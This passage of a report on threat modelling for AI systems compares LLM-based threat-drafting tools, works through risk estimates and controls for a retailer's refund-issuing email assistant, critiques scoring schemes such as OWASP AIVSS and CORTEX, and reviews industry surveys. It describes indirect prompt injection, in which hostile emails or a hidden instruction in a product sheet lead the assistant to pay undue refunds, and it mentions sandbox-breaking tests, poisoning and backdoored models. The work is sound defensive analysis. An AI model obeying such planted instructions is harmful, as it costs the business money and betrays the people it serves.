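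| Tool and input | Cloud application | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool | 4 of 7 | 35 of 63 |
| ThreMoLIA, diagram only | 7 of 7 | 46 of 63 |
| ThreMoLIA, with some project documents | Not run | 54 of 63 |
| ThreMoLIA, with more documents | Not run | 52 of 63 |
| ThreMoLIA, both document runs combined | Not run | 58 of 63 |

At its best, ThreMoLIA covered 65 of the 70 vulnerabilities, and Microsoft's tool covered 39. Microsoft's tool missed all ten AI vulnerabilities, while ThreMoLIA's best runs covered all ten. But those ten account for less than half of the 26-vulnerability gap, so a drafting tool may be useful for the ordinary parts of a system too. More documents did not always help, since the run with the most input covered two fewer vulnerabilities than the run before it. Combining the two runs did help, which is a reason to run such a tool more than once.

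These figures need some caution because Adamov and colleagues developed ThreMoLIA themselves and did not count false alarms. They correctly argue that a threat can be valid even if the application has no matching flaw, but under their scoring, a tool that listed every published attack would get a perfect score. GPT-5's training data may also have included both applications. Adamov and colleagues renamed them to reduce that risk, but a model might still recognise a familiar design.

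LLM-based tools do less well when compared with human work. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with the work of novices and experts on two systems that use biometric login. The tools' threats were somewhat similar to the human ones, but the tools performed poorly, particularly on expert-level threats. How people prompted the tools mattered about as much as the model's reasoning ability. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested three models on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models found plausible threats, including some not on the list, but their output lacked the depth and reliability of expert work.

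Smaller models can struggle even to classify threats that someone else has found. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight fairly small models on six threats to 5G networks, asking which STRIDE types applied to each. The larger ones generally did better but were still unreliable, and extra training on security or telecoms text did not consistently help. Some answers contained invented types or explanations that contradicted the label. Six threats is a very small sample, and the result may not apply to the largest models.

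Grofsky (2025) tested AegisShield, his own tool for drafting threats, on 15 case studies that contained 243 threats. The tool produced more than 8,000 threats. He found that they were similar in meaning to threats written by experts, and that the tool could link 85.4% of them to a technique in ATT&CK. These results show that the threats read like real ones, but not whether the systems had them.

The test results are therefore more consistent than their headlines suggest. Drafting tools produce long lists that include many of the right threats, but nobody has measured well how much else is on the lists. If a tool gave the retailer 120 threats and an analyst spent five minutes on each, checking them would take ten hours. The newest model named in these tests is GPT-5, and newer ones may well do better.

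A drafting tool is probably most useful after the team has made its own list. People who see a long, confidently worded draft first may correct it without asking what it omits. The retailer should also check where its diagram goes, because a drawing that shows where the payment key is stored would help an attacker.

### Whether AI needs its own method

The argument for keeping STRIDE is that its types describe what happens to a system, and new attack techniques usually lead to familiar results. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) fits 507 kinds of attack on language models, drawn from 932 papers, into a matrix based on STRIDE. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) uses STRIDE to compare the security of different designs for systems that contain a language model. Even methods built for AI often end up using the same six types, as both versions of STRIDE-AI do. On this view, a team should keep STRIDE and teach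 its analysts about AI attacks.

But it's much easier for analysts to classify an attack they know than to discover one they don't. Shostack, who has long taught and written about STRIDE, says on his blog, Shostack + Friends, that he would not generally expect a STRIDE analysis to uncover perturbation attacks (evasion by small changes to an input) unless the analysts had special training. *Threat Modeling for AI* proposes a method that doesn't depend on what each analyst knows. Defenders record what an attacker could do to each asset, and software compares these capabilities with a database of attacks and what each one requires. When someone publishes a new attack, a specialist adds it to the database once, and every team can check its existing records against it. This would be valuable for a company with 200 AI systems, but it would save little work for the retailer, which has only one assistant.

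Adamov and colleagues ran Microsoft's tool once on each application and scored its output. Its poor result on AI vulnerabilities therefore reflects a fixed set of rules, and doesn't show how well an analyst using STRIDE would do. A useful experiment would give two groups the same training in AI attacks and the same system, then have one group use plain STRIDE and the other a method designed for AI threats. Neither von der Assen and colleagues nor Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues ran such an experiment.

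Until someone does, it seems sensible to assume that knowledge of the attacks matters more than the choice of method. A team with a trained analyst can use STRIDE alongside an AI catalogue. A team without one would do better with a tool like ThreatFinderAI, which supplies the knowledge, as the pharmacist's result suggests. Either team should also ask two questions to cover gaps in the methods that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tested: who supplies each part and what is in it, and what could the model do if it followed a stranger's instructions completely? In that case, the email assistant as designed could issue up to €2,000 a day in refunds, less whatever the returns check stops, and make any promise that a busy member of staff fails to notice in a draft.

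## Rating risks, accepting them and deciding when to reassess

Threat modelling usually identifies more threats than a team can deal with, so the team has to decide which ones matter most. The common approach is to rate each threat by likelihood (how often it will probably happen) and impact (how much harm it would do each time). Many teams score both from 1 to 5 and multiply the two.

Multiplying likelihood by impact can mislead. In the email assistant example, an undue refund of €20 might rate 5 for likelihood and 1 for impact, while leaking a customer's address to her violent former partner might rate 1 and 5. Both products are 5, but the retailer should not treat the two risks alike. The ratings are ranks, so an impact of 5 may be thousands of times as bad as an impact of 1. A team should therefore keep the two ratings separate and, where it can, use real quantities such as euros lost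 or the number of refunds.

### Why likelihood is hard to set for AI threats

Impact is usually easier to rate than likelihood. The retailer knows its refund cap and can count the orders that the lookup tool can reach. It would normally estimate likelihood from past incidents, but AI systems have a short record. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) counted 42 cases of prompt injection and manipulation in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,200 events. The retailer can't use that figure to predict how many of next month's emails will be hostile, because the count leaves out unreported attacks and nobody knows how many systems faced similar attacks and resisted them.

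Attackers can also repeat an attack on a language model at almost no cost, so a low success rate per attempt does not mean the overall risk is low. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The success rate also changes with the model version, as Anthropic's sandbox-breaking tests showed, and with how the software prepares the model's input, as Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz found with their chatbot. The rate fell in both cases, but a later model version or a careless edit to the prompt could raise it.

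### An estimate for the email assistant

Suppose the retailer receives 10 hostile emails a month, and 5% of them lead to an undue refund despite every check. Both numbers are invented. A real retailer might use past fraud to estimate the number of emails and an attack test to estimate the success rate, but neither estimate would be very accurate.

These inputs give 12 × 10 × 0.05 = 6 undue refunds a year. At up to €200 each, they would cost at most €1,200. The chance of at least one undue refund in a year is 1 − 0.95^120, or 99.8%.

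With 1,000 hostile emails a month and the same success rate, the retailer would lose up to €10,000 a month on about 50 undue refunds. The chance of at least one undue refund in a year would rise only from 99.8% to practically 100%. If the team rated likelihood by that chance, both cases would get a 5, although one costs 100 times as much as the other. For a repeatable attack, the team should instead estimate the number of successes per year.

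The estimate is sensitive to its inputs. If the true success rate is between 1% and 15%, and the retailer receives between 10 and 1,000 hostile emails a month, the yearly loss could be anywhere from €240 to €360,000. That range is too wide for a budget. The number of hostile emails is the more uncertain input, so the retailer would probably learn more by counting suspicious emails than by measuring the success rate more precisely.

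The calculation also assumes that every email has the same chance of succeeding. But a fraudster who finds a wording that works will reuse it. At a 5% success rate, he needs 20 emails on average to find one. If that wording then works 80% of the time, his other 980 emails that month would produce about 780 refunds, worth more than €150,000. The retailer's daily limit of €2,000 would cap the month's loss at about €60,000.

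### What a cap, a rate limit and human approval change

The expected loss is the number of attempts, times the success rate, times the loss per success, and each kind of control acts on a different part of that product. Suppose the retailer considers three changes:

- lowering the cap on each refund from €200 to €50
- letting each customer account send at most three emails a month that can lead to an automatic refund
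- having staff approve every refund, on the assumption that they reject 90% of the undue ones

In the table, the 10 hostile emails come from 10 different accounts and the 1,000 come from 20 accounts. All the figures are illustrative.

| Control | What it changes | Yearly loss at 10 hostile emails a month | Monthly loss at 1,000 hostile emails a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | Nothing | €1,200 | €10,000 |
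| Cap of €50 | Loss per success | €300 | €2,500 |
| Three emails per account | Number of attempts | €1,200 | €600 |
| Human approval | Success rate | €120 | €1,000 |
| All three | All of these | €30 | €15 |

The lower cap does not reduce the number of undue refunds, and it would make honest customers with larger claims wait for staff. The rate limit does nothing against ten people who send one email each, but it works well against one person who sends hundreds, and it would still work if a new model version were easier to fool. That person could open more accounts, but each would need a genuine order to refund.

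Human approval takes staff time. If the assistant requests 600 refunds a month and each takes two minutes to check, the checks take 20 hours a month. At €25 an hour, they cost €500 a month, or €6,000 a year, which is more than the €1,080 of losses they would prevent in the quieter case. At 1,000 hostile emails a month, they would prevent €9,000 of losses every month. The retailer might therefore prepare the approval step in advance and switch it on when attacks increase.

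The daily limit of €2,000 makes little difference to these averages, because 50 undue refunds spread over a month cost only about €330 a day. The limit matters when many attacks succeed on the same day.

### OWASP's score for agents

Several groups have published scoring schemes so that teams don't have to invent their own. OWASP has one for AI agents, AIVSS, and released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

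The calculation starts with a score from CVSS 4.0, a widely used system that rates the technical severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. The assessor then gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten features:

- acting without human approval
- powerful tools
- control through natural language
- use of context
- variable behaviour
- opacity
- memory
- changing identity
- work with other agents
- ability to modify itself

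A threat multiplier reflects how far exploitation of a flaw has progressed: 1.00 if attackers already exploit it, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.50 if it is only theoretical. A mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or no mitigation, 0.83 for partial, and 0.67 for strong.

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of features ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

Suppose an assessor gives the email assistant's exposure to indirect prompt injection a CVSS score of 6.0. The assistant pays refunds without approval and acts on natural language, so it gets 1 for each of those features. It might get 0.5 each for tools, context, variable behaviour and opacity, and 0 for the rest. The features add up to 4, so the uplift is 4 × 0.4 × 0.97, or 1.55. The score is then 7.6 with weak or no mitigation, 6.3 with partial mitigation and 5.1 with strong mitigation. Rating the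 mitigation "strong" instead of "weak" therefore lowers the score by 2.5 points, which is more than the 1.55 points that all ten features add. It also brings the score below the original 6.0, although OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor.

OWASP sensibly tells assessors to assume weak mitigation unless they can demonstrate that their measures work under realistic conditions. It also tells them not to average scores and to treat a 9.4 and a 9.7 as equivalent, because both are critical. Only the order of the scores is meaningful, not the distance between them, yet the formula adds and multiplies numbers that have the same limitation.

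The scheme is least helpful for ranking flaws in the most powerful agents. If all ten features score 1 and the threat multiplier has its default value of 0.97, a flaw with a CVSS score of 2.0 rises to 9.8 and one with 9.0 rises to 10.0. A small flaw in such an agent may be dangerous, and the scheme is meant to reflect that. But scores this close together would give a team with twenty flaws little help in deciding which to repair first.

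OWASP calls the 0.67 for strong mitigation a provisional value that the designers agreed on, and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their mitigations work. It is also developing a companion method that uses decision trees instead of a formula.

### CORTEX

CORTEX scores 29 groups of AI vulnerabilities between 0 and 1. Likelihood (L), from 0 to 5, depends on how often a group appears in the AI Incident Database compared with the others. Impact (I), from 1 to 5, reflects the kind of harm, who is exposed to it and which laws it might breach. Five modifiers between 0 and 1 describe the sensitivity of the setting (C), the governance tier (G), technical exposure (T), the deployment environment (E) and the risk left after safeguards (R). With the default weights, the formulas are:

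U = 1 − e^(−k × L × I)

Score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

The constant k sets how steeply U rises. For a general-purpose public chatbot, prompt injection has a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 4, which gives a U of 0.909 and a final score of 0.756. Training data poisoning gets the same score, so the comparison would not help the retailer, which uses a hosted model and worries far more about prompt injection.

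The modifiers contribute 0.438 to the score for such a chatbot, so even a vulnerability with a likelihood of 0 scores 0.438. The highest score among the 29 groups is 0.770. Raising L × I from 0 to 5 adds 0.451 to U, but raising it from 20 to 25 adds only 0.041. This is the opposite of what Muhammad and colleagues say, which is that the curve makes combinations of high likelihood and high impact rise disproportionately.

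The governance modifier is also odd because a higher value raises the risk score, yet the published bands give a company with externally audited AI management a higher value than one with immature governance. The modifier appears to mix up how much oversight a system needs with how much it has.

The final layer is a simulation that varies the inputs 10,000 times and reports a median, a 90th percentile and a measure of spread. Showing uncertainty is a good idea, but the published example varies likelihood by only 10% either way, while the number of attacks in the email assistant example was uncertain by a factor of 100.

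Muhammad and colleagues base their categories on real incidents and check severity against two other public sources. They say they assigned each of the 1,200 or more incidents to one of the 29 groups, but the counts in their table add up to 624. The 29 scores show how the formula behaves but don't establish that vulnerabilities with higher scores do more harm.

### Rules based on ATLAS

*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* rates feasibility instead of estimating likelihood. Feasibility is how achievable an attack technique would be, given the controls an assessor can find evidence for. The framework takes its techniques and mitigations from one fixed release of MITRE's ATLAS.

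The assessor inspects files such as configuration settings and scan reports, and scores each control from 0 to 3. Rules then combine the controls into mitigations. A mitigation is only as strong as its weakest mandatory control, but where several controls can substitute for each other, the strongest one counts. The team decides beforehand which mitigations are core to stopping a technique and which are optional. The technique gets the first level in this table whose condition is true:

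| Feasibility | Condition |
|---|---|
| 3 (highest) | A core mitigation scores 0 |
| 2 | A core mitigation scores 1, or an optional one scores 0 |
| 1 | A core mitigation scores 2, or an optional one scores 1 |
| 0 (lowest) | Every core mitigation scores 3, and every optional one at least 2 |

Suppose the retailer treats restrictions on the refund tool as a core mitigation, with access control and rate limiting as its mandatory controls. If access control scores 3 and rate limiting scores 1, the mitigation scores 1 and feasibility can't fall below 2. Better access control wouldn't change either result, so the retailer would know to improve rate limiting.

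The output is a feasibility level and an impact level for each technique, traceable to the files that produced them. The system's owner is supposed to supply the impact levels, but in the experiments the researchers gave every technique an impact level of 2 because public code doesn't show how people use a system.

The researchers used a solver to search for inputs that would break the rules, such as the rule that improving a control can never raise an attack's feasibility. They found none in 302 checks. The result proves that the rules are consistent, but not that they describe real attacks correctly.

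The researchers then assessed five open-source projects against 54 techniques, using the 15 of their 62 controls that were visible in public code. Hypothetically raising as many as eight controls to the top level lowered the overall index by 7% to 18%, but between 19 and 43 techniques in each project stayed at level 3. When the researchers added an automatic component list and a code scanner to two of the projects, one technique in each moved from level 1 to level 0. None of the 15 controls deals with what enters a model's prompt, so the experiments provide little evidence about the email assistant's main threat.

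The scores depend heavily on the rules chosen. When the researchers treated every control as mandatory, all 54 techniques in all five projects scored 3, both before and after the improvements. Missing evidence also counts as a missing control, which is reasonable for an audit but can make a well-run organisation look careless.

The rating is deterministic only after a person has scored the controls. Two assessors scored 30 controls in two of the projects and agreed exactly on 60% of them. All but one of the other scores differed by a single level. The researchers conclude that such differences are unlikely to dominate the results. But a single level can matter, because a technique is rated at maximum feasibility when a core mitigation drops from 1 to 0. For each project, one assessor gave the publication of release checksums a 1 and the other gave it a 0.

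### Whether a score adds information

A score can't contain more information than its inputs. If the retailer doesn't know whether to expect 10 hostile emails or 1,000, calculating a score of 7.6 won't help it find out. The decimal may even hide this uncertainty, since a manager who sees 7.6 and 6.3 will naturally assume that the scores are based on measurements.

People who build scoring schemes reply that the realistic alternative is unaided judgement, which is no more accurate and much harder to check. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* points out that assessors can read the same evidence differently, and that purchasing decisions, release approvals and regulatory reviews need visible reasoning from evidence to conclusion. Muhammad and colleagues add that without numbers, engineers can't easily tell whether retraining a model has reduced its risk. On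 this view, a score is useful if two assessors can reproduce it and an auditor can see why it changed, even if nobody can express it in euros.

This is a good argument for fixed rules and recorded evidence, but a weaker one for a single number, because two teams can agree on the same wrong answer. With default settings, every team that uses CORTEX for a public chatbot will rate prompt injection and data poisoning equally, however different their systems are. The argument fits the rule-based framework better, because that framework keeps a separate result for each technique and shows which control to improve. Its overall index is presented as a secondary summary.

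A company with 200 AI systems could reasonably use a score to decide which to examine first. The retailer has only one assistant, and would learn more from writing down its estimates of attempts, success rate and loss. If a customer or auditor insists on a score, the retailer should record the inputs and the scheme's version beside it, so a later reader can see whether a drop from 7.6 to 5.1 came from a new control or a more lenient assessor.

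### Recording and accepting the remaining risk

Whether a risk is acceptable depends on what the organisation is willing to lose and who else could get hurt, so no score can determine it. In task PW.1.2 of SP 800-218A, Booth and colleagues ask for a continuing record of requirements, risks and design decisions, but they add no AI-specific advice on how to keep one and don't say who should accept the risk that remains.

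A sensible rule is that the person who accepts a risk should answer for the loss and have the authority to pay for more protection. That usually excludes the developers, who may want to launch, and the supplier, who loses nothing if the retailer pays an undue refund. In the email assistant example, the finance manager owns the refund objective, so she would sign an entry like this one:

| Field | Illustrative entry |
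|---|---|
| Risk | A hostile email obtains an undue refund |
| Assumptions | 10 hostile emails a month; 5% succeed |
| Basis | Past fraud reports; an attack test on a named model and prompt version |
| Expected loss | Up to €1,200 a year; anywhere from €240 to €360,000 if the assumptions are wrong |
| Measures in place | Sender and returns checks; €200 cap; €2,000 daily limit |
| Decision | Accept losses of up to €2,500 a year |
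| Accepted by | Finance manager |
| Expires | After 12 months, or after any change that reopens the assessment |
| Warning sign | Three undue refunds in one month |

If the assumptions were right, three or more undue refunds would occur in only about 1% of months. A month with that many probably means that attacks have become more frequent or more successful. The team can detect this only if somebody compares paid refunds with the warehouse's and courier's records every month. The team should also agree on a response, such as holding refunds for staff approval until someone has found the cause.

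The finance manager can accept the risk of losing the retailer's own money, but she is poorly placed to accept danger to a customer who is hiding from a former partner, because the customer would bear the harm and has not consented to it. For such a risk, the retailer should remove the model's access to other people's addresses, so that the remaining risk is an ordinary fault in the lookup code. An executive should review that remaining risk before launch, but accepting it does not remove any legal duty to protect personal data.

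### Changes that should reopen the assessment

A signed entry applies only to the system that the team assessed. Two tasks in SP 800-218A, both high priority, deal with change. PW.1.1 suggests updating the risk model for later model versions, and PW.8.2 more firmly recommends retesting an AI model when someone retrains it or adds new data sources. Neither task mentions new tools, changed prompts or wider permissions, although any of these can matter more to the retailer than a new model does.

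| Change | Example for the email assistant | In SP 800-218A | What to redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | The supplier replaces the model | PW.1.1; PW.8.2 if retrained | Attack tests; loss estimate |
| New data source | The assistant starts to read product reviews | PW.8.2 | Diagram; threat list; attack tests |
| New tool | The assistant can change delivery addresses | Not named | Diagram; threat list; impact |
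| Changed prompt | An edit removes the markers around customers' text | Not named | Attack tests |
| Wider permissions | The refund cap rises from €200 to €500 | Not named | Impact; acceptance |

The phrase "new data sources" in PW.8.2 is ambiguous for a system that retrieves documents. Booth and colleagues write about retesting models, so it may refer only to training data. The retailer should read it as including retrieved documents too, because product reviews would let anyone supply text to the model.

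Wider permissions are easy to overlook, since the model doesn't change and every attack test would give the same result as before. But with a refund cap of €500, the same six undue refunds a year could cost €3,000, more than the finance manager agreed to accept.

People would soon avoid a full reassessment after every edit because it would be tedious. The retailer could run automatic attack tests after any change to the model or prompt, and bring the team together only when a change adds a source, a tool or a permission. Booth and colleagues similarly suggest automating tests where possible. Each change request could include a short form for marking which rows of the table apply.

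The automatic tests have to include enough attacks to detect a change in the success rate. Suppose the rate was 5%. The retailer sends 100 test attacks to the new version and raises an alarm if 10 or more succeed. If the rate has doubled to 10%, the alarm goes off only about 55% of the time. With 300 independent attacks and a threshold of 23 successes, it goes off more than 90% of the time. If the rate is still 5%, either test gives a false alarm about 3% of the time.

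Some changes that affect risk happen outside the system. Booth and colleagues recommend monitoring databases of vulnerabilities and incidents for AI-related problems. If researchers published a wording that defeats the supplier's model, the retailer's 5% could be out of date the same day, even if the model, prompt and tools hadn't changed. The retailer should therefore also reopen the assessment when an attack is published, starting by testing that wording against the assistant.

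## What organisations do in practice

It is hard to find good figures on how many organisations model the threats to their AI components, at what stage, or with which frameworks. Most surveys cover related matters, such as whether a company assesses AI tools before deploying them, and rely on self-reported answers. They suggest that awareness has grown since 2020, but that many organisations using AI still have no security process for it.

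### Industry in 2020

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt by a Microsoft team to find out how well prepared companies were. The team interviewed 28 organisations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. At each one, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. All 28 organisations knew the Security Development Lifecycle from ordinary software and had fairly mature machine learning projects.

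Even so, 22 of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer said they lacked the right tools to secure those projects. (The paper's introduction says 25 of 28, which doesn't match its results.) Only five had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Six, all of them large companies or government bodies, were prepared to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst, whose main worries were targeted phishing and malware, thought attacks on models were "futuristic".

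When asked which single attack would hurt most, ten organisations chose data poisoning and six chose model theft. None chose an attack on the machine learning supply chain, although four chose a backdoored model, which can come through that supply chain. The counts add up to 29 for 28 organisations, so small differences between them mean little.

Many of the security analysts interviewed also wrongly expected toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch to be secure against these attacks already, perhaps because large companies had released them. Ten organisations used machine learning as a hosted service, and one respondent expected the supplier to provide robust algorithms. The retailer in the email assistant example could easily make the same assumption, but its supplier has no control over the refund tool.

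The sample included no start-ups, and most of the organisations operated in the US or Europe. It also leaned towards fields such as cybersecurity and health care, where one would expect better preparation, so organisations in general were probably less prepared than the results suggest. Siva Kumar and colleagues used their results to argue for changes to the Security Development Lifecycle, including a catalogue of attacks on machine learning like the one MITRE kept for ordinary networks. ATLAS now provides such a catalogue.

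### What outsiders can reach

Which attacks an outsider could carry out depends on what they can see and change, so a team can't tell from a list of attacks alone. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) compared the access that academic papers assume with the access that companies actually give. Between April and July 2023, they surveyed 271 people who work with AI, of whom 201 answered every question. About half had models in production. They recruited through personal contacts, LinkedIn and online communities and paid nobody, so people interested in the subject may have been more likely to answer.

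The most common arrangement, reported by 32.8%, let outsiders query the model and see its output but gave them no access to its weights or training data. Another 25.1% gave outsiders none of this access. Only 4.1% let outsiders both submit inputs and inspect the model, which the strongest evasion attacks require.

The number of queries also differs from what researchers assume. The two right-hand columns of the table count published attacks by the number of queries they need.

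| Queries an outsider can send | Respondents | Evasion attacks | Model theft attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| No limit | 15.6% | – | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – | – |

Most of the evasion attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries, and fewer than 5% of respondents reported a query limit in that range. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research often assumes too much access. This fairly describes the typical system, but an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on systems that allow more, and about 24% of respondents either allowed more than 1,000 or set no limit. The researchers make the same point about attacks that need fewer queries.

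Research on data poisoning shows a similar mismatch with practice. Of the 16 papers considered, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter 10 to 30% of the training data, yet 71.6% of respondents said outsiders had no access to their training data. Attackers can still poison closed data indirectly through public sources. Among respondents with closed training data, 47.1% used no public data, but about 17% took more than half of their data from public sources. An attacker would rarely control all of those sources, so the public share is an upper limit on how much data the attacker could alter this way.

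An attacker may not need the company's own data. Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned models made by someone else, and a tampered model would bypass every protection around that data. No organisation put this supply chain threat first in 2020.

The survey is less informative about systems like the email assistant. The six attacks Grosse and colleagues studied did not include prompt injection, and they didn't send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with products such as ChatGPT. By their measures, the assistant would look fairly well protected, since a fraudster can't see the weights or the training data and learns only from the replies and refunds. But if he rehearses through his own account with the supplier, he can send as many queries as he is willing to pay for. For each route, including those outside the company's own system, a threat model should therefore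 record what access the attacker has, how many attempts he gets and what he sees afterwards.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

The most representative recent figures come from DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), official UK statistics collected between August and December 2025. About 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of these, 24% had security practices for managing its risks, or about 7% of all businesses. The share may be higher among businesses already using AI, because those only considering it have little AI to protect yet.

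The AI figure looks less surprising given that only 30% of businesses had carried out any risk assessment covering cyber security, and 15% reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers. Many companies without a process for AI therefore probably lack the ordinary risk assessment process that it would extend. The analyst's concern about phishing in 2020 also has some support, since 38% of businesses reported a phishing attack in the past year.

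An earlier study, the UK government's *AI Cyber Security Survey Report*, found that 47% of businesses using AI had no security practices specific to it and 13% were unsure. Up to 40% therefore had some, but this does not show that practice has since got worse, because the figure covers only current users of AI. The sample of 350 businesses in seven sectors also included some chosen because they were likely to use a lot of AI, according to Stedman, who works for the company that ran the survey. Buying external software or ready-made systems was the most common way to adopt every type of AI in the survey, while about one business in five developed machine learning itself. For most of the others, the main subjects of a threat model would be a supplier's product and the data and permissions they give it.

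The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) found that 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment, up from 37% a year earlier. Of all organisations, 40% reviewed their tools periodically and 24% only once. According to AB magazine, the 804 respondents, from 92 countries, were senior executives, academics and leaders from civil society and the public sector. Such people often work for large organisations with security departments, so the Forum's 64% and the UK figure of 24% could both be accurate. An "assessment" could also range from a short supplier questionnaire to a full threat model.

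Black Duck (2026), which sells application security, based the latest edition of its Building Security In Maturity Model on assessments of 111 organisations. The assessors conduct interviews and gather evidence, which should be more reliable than an online form. But participating organisations usually have a security programme already, and Black Duck has a commercial interest in persuading others to buy one.

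In the previous edition, Black Duck reported that most participants had yet to define the new attack surface that AI created, and that the use of adversarial tests had more than doubled. If few organisations used these tests before, most may still not do so. In its summary of the latest edition, Black Duck says that leading organisations are adding AI to their existing design reviews, policies and risk assessments. It doesn't name them, and its description concerns the use of AI to develop software. A company may review AI-generated code carefully without assessing what a model inside its product could do.

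Academic evidence on threat modelling itself is limited. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues note that little is known about whether practitioners accept the new methods or how much effort it takes to fit them into existing work. Their own survey had seven respondents.

### One review or two

An organisation that already reviews software designs has to decide whether to cover AI in that review or create a separate one. In July 2025, 12 people from six US government agencies met and raised arguments for both options. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) summarises these arguments without naming who made them, as the meeting's rules required.

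Participants at one of the researchers' summits argued that systems built on language models are still software. Flaws in these systems can be listed in CVE, the public register of known vulnerabilities, and matched to existing types of weakness. On this view, someone who analyses such a system as AI misses most of the problem. Participants at earlier summits had not said this.

The published summary doesn't argue against having any separate process for AI, though that point could easily be extended into such an argument. In the same session, participants worried that data scientists, who may have had no security training, develop many AI systems. They also wanted to keep language models well away from weapons systems because the risks of using the models are poorly understood. These concerns come from a small meeting about software supply chains, so they don't show how many data scientists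 lack training.

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference, for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026). They found that those with a background in security were more likely to be concerned about attacks on machine learning. They found no such link for a background in machine learning, but ten of the twelve had worked with machine learning, which left only two people for comparison. Of the six relationships they tested, only the one for privacy would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. They also cite a study of 72 practitioners, which found low awareness of security and privacy threats because functionality took priority.

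The argument for a separate review is that ordinary reviewers don't know what to look for. Jedrzejewski and colleagues argue that standard security practices are likely to overlook or mishandle threats specific to language models. They don't measure how often this happens, but the later test, in which Microsoft's threat modelling tool missed all ten AI vulnerabilities in an imitation bank, supports their claim. The 2020 interviews also showed gaps in security staff's knowledge. A specialist review would at least ensure that somebody asked about training data, hidden instructions and model updates.

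Many serious threats fall partly under each of the two reviews. In the case of the kettle's product sheet, with its hidden refund instruction, an AI specialist might test the model, find that it obeys 5% of hidden instructions, and assume that the refund tool has suitable limits. A security engineer might examine the refund tool, see a valid request from an authorised program, and approve it. Both have done competent work, but neither has asked for a check that the kettle was returned.

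A single review that includes people with both kinds of knowledge is therefore better for most systems. It also fits the summit participants' argument, because refund limits and access checks are ordinary software. A company that trains its own models has good reason to add a review before training, because it settles questions about data months before anyone designs the product. The results should still go to the main review.

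For the email assistant, the retailer might add AI to its usual design review like this (the details are invented):

- **People:** the lead developer, a security engineer, the finance manager, and someone who knows how attackers manipulate language models. A small retailer may have to hire the last of these for a day.
- **Added questions:** who could have written each piece of text the model reads, what the model could do if it obeyed a stranger completely, and what happens when the supplier changes it.
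- **Results:** an updated diagram, a list of threats, and at least one new or confirmed requirement for each threat the team decides to reduce, with an owner and a test.

### What companies say and what others have checked

Microsoft's published guidance also adds AI questions to existing design reviews, but the announcement of its SDL for AI doesn't specify who should attend a review or what the attendees must produce. These documents describe what Microsoft expects of its teams but don't report how often the teams follow the guidance or how many threats they find.

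Microsoft began its original lifecycle after the Code Red worm of 2001, when it stopped developing new software for two months to fix known security bugs. Siva Kumar and colleagues write that the number of reported vulnerabilities later fell by 45% from Windows XP to Windows Vista, and by 91% from SQL Server 2000 to SQL Server 2005. The fall in SQL Server is large enough that the process probably helped. But these are Microsoft's figures about its own products, much else changed between versions, and the number of reported flaws depends partly on how hard people look for them. The figures also predate any AI-specific steps.

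Sometimes a failure reveals a gap in the risk assessment, as happened with Anthropic's evaluations. A company would rather learn about such a gap from a reviewer who is free to look beyond the system diagram.

Government buyers have the same difficulty checking what companies tell them. Since 2023, software suppliers to the US government have had a form for declaring that they follow secure development practices drawn from NIST's framework. Hamer and colleagues report that chief executives could make the declaration to the best of their ability. Participants at the summit compared this to a clean kitchen, which doesn't guarantee safe food. A 2025 order called for machine-readable technical evidence, but a later order withdrew that requirement. The form was still in effect at the time of the summit.

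Some of the agencies have therefore checked suppliers' software themselves. One participant described asking for a supplier's source code, testing it and using it to produce a list of components. Another described studying how a supplier's software behaves, then asking the supplier to provide its own list or allow a simulation. Even government agencies met resistance when they asked for complete lists of components, although one found that its size helped.

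The retailer can ask a model supplier to show one threat that the supplier found in a design review, the resulting requirement and the latest test of that requirement, with confidential details removed. The retailer can't demand the supplier's code, but it can repeat the test itself if the requirement concerns something it can observe, such as the version identifier in each response.
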